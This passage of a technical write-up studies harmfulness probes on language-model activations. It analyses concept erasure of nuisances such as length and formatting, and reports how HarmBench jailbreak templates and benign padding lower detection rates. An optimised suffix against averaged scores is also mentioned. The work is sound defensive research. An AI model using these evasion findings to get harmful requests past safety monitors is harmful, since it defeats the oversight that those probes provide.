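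Erasing length information works only if length changes the activations of harmful and benign prompts in the same direction. The developer could test this with even a few short harmful prompts by checking whether the probe still scores them lower than long harmful prompts.

Discarding the short benign prompts would also remove the shortcut in this example, because all the remaining prompts are long. That becomes impractical with several nuisances, since few benign prompts may match the harmful ones in length, topic and format at once. An eraser can instead use large collections of benign prompts that a program has labelled for length and formatting, while leaving all the original prompts available for training the probe.

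The calculation shows what is possible under favourable assumptions, but no experiment with a harmfulness probe has compared these two uses of the same benign prompts on unseen attacks.

### Conditions for a gain

Erasure can improve detection only if the developer has labelled the nuisance that misleads the probe, or one with a very similar direction. Let the columns of $Q$ be perpendicular unit vectors that span the deleted directions, and let $v$ be the shift that a new attack's formatting causes in the activations. After an orthogonal eraser, the formatting still changes the score by

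$$w^\top (I - QQ^\top)\,v$$

where $w$ is the probe's weight vector. If half of the squared length of $v$ lies in the deleted directions, the remaining shift still has 71% of the original length. An eraser fitted on numbered lists may therefore do little about an attack that arrives as a table or a piece of code.

*Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) analyses a related method, training on trick questions, which is meant to make a language model less sensitive to how a dangerous request is worded. Its simplified linear model also represents surface form as directions in activation space. In this model, whether the benefit carries over to an unseen wrapper (the text an attacker puts around a request) depends on how much the wrapper's directions overlap with those that varied in training. The analysis assumes that the training works on the trick questions. By the same logic, a developer who wants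 an eraser to cover new formats should fit it on many different formats.

The association between nuisance and harm must also become weaker at deployment, often by a lot. In the running example, training has an association of 0.8. If long and short prompts remain equally common and half of all prompts are harmful, the formula for mixed lengths gives the point at which erasure starts to help:

| Eraser | Helps when the association at deployment is below |
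|---|---|
| LEACE | 0.14 |
| Deletes only $x_2$ | 0.54 |

If the association fell from 0.8 to 0.3, ordinary LEACE would still lower the probe's AUROC, from 0.87 to 0.79, while deleting only $x_2$ would raise it to 0.92. These thresholds are specific to the example, but a developer can calculate them for a real probe from the four AUROCs. When harm and the nuisance occupy different directions, a within-label eraser, or one fitted on balanced or benign prompts, should start to help after a much smaller change in the association than ordinary LEACE requires.

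The deletion must also leave enough evidence of harm in the activations, and tests on familiar data may not show which evidence will still be present in a new attack. A direction that adds nothing to the AUROC in training could be the only one that detects the new attack. This is another reason to delete few directions and to test on several held-out attack families, both with and without the nuisance found in the training attacks.

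SPLINCE and joint subspace estimation improved results in other fields, in experiments that used a known, labelled nuisance variable and deliberately changed its correlation with the target label at test time. The developer of a harmfulness probe would know much less about how the next attack will differ from the training data.

### Attacks that erasure cannot recover

Some probes fail because the activation they read no longer contains much evidence of harm. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the last-token activations of plain harmful and benign prompts, then put unseen harmful requests into jailbreak templates from HarmBench. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each probe flagged.

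| Prompts | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 95.0% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| Same requests in jailbreak templates | 72.2% | 86.9% | 63.6% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts | 23.0% | 32.5% | 36.0% |

The probes first reduced each activation to 64 numbers, so Doda tested whether that was too few. Using 1,024 instead raised detection of wrapped requests from 72.2% to 78.0% on Llama, barely changed it on Mistral and lowered it from 63.6% to 55.7% on OLMo3.

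Doda next measured how much of the differences between prompts lay within the 64 directions that the probe could read. These directions contained 9.0% to 12.6% of the squared length of the difference between plain harmful and benign training prompts, but only 2.4% to 3.5% of that between missed jailbreaks and benign training prompts. A random direction in the 4,096-dimensional space would average 1.6%, so the missed jailbreaks differed from benign prompts mostly in ways the probe could not detect.

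Whether erasure could help depends on what the wrapper does to the activation. In a simple model, let $y$ be +1 for a harmful request and −1 for a benign one, and let $u$ be the harm direction. The last-token activation of a wrapped prompt is

$$x = \kappa\,y\,u + v + \varepsilon$$

where $v$ is a shift caused by the wrapper, $\kappa$ is the fraction of the harm signal that remains and $\varepsilon$ is noise. For a plain prompt, $v = 0$ and $\kappa = 1$. Deleting $v$ can stop the wrapper from lowering the score, if the developer has examples of that wrapper and $v$ points in a different direction from $u$. It cannot restore a signal that the wrapper has weakened. If the average scores of harmful and benign prompts are four standard deviations apart without a wrapper, the AUROC is 0.998. If the wrapper leaves a quarter of the signal, the AUROC among wrapped prompts is at most 0.76.

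Doda did not put benign requests into the same templates, so the experiment cannot separate a shift from a weakened signal. Either way, an eraser fitted to length, topic or formatting in plain prompts would have had no examples to learn the wrapper's direction from.

Earlier tokens may still contain the missing evidence. The probe flagged the original request in every missed jailbreak where Doda could locate it. However, it also fired somewhere in every harmless XSTest prompt, so a high score at one token is weak evidence of harm. A better method compared the whole sequence of activations with two statistical models, one fitted on harmful prompts and one on benign ones. It caught 97% to 98% of the wrapped requests and flagged 6% to 15% of the XSTest prompts. Doda presents it as a diagnostic tool and leaves length-controlled jailbreaks to future work, so length or the template itself could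 account for some of the gain.

Padding weakens the signal in a more predictable way when a probe averages activations over tokens. If an attacker adds $n$ benign tokens to a request of $m$ tokens, and the added text does not change the original activations, the average is

$$\bar{x} = \frac{m\,\bar{x}_{\text{request}} + n\,\bar{x}_{\text{padding}}}{m+n}$$

The request's contribution is multiplied by $m/(m+n)$, which shrinks it. Deleting a length direction does not undo this, because the eraser applies the same map to every prompt and so cannot enlarge the harm signal only in padded ones.

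Bosco and Srinivasan observed this effect on Falcon-Mamba. Their averaging detector flagged only 6% of harmful prompts after they appended eight benign sentences to each. They found two fixes that left the activations unchanged. The padded prompts still scored well above ordinary benign ones, so resetting the threshold to allow a 1% false-positive rate restored detection of every prompt, even with 256 added sentences. Giving more weight to the tokens with the highest harm scores also worked, and it resisted a suffix that they had optimised to lower the averaged score.
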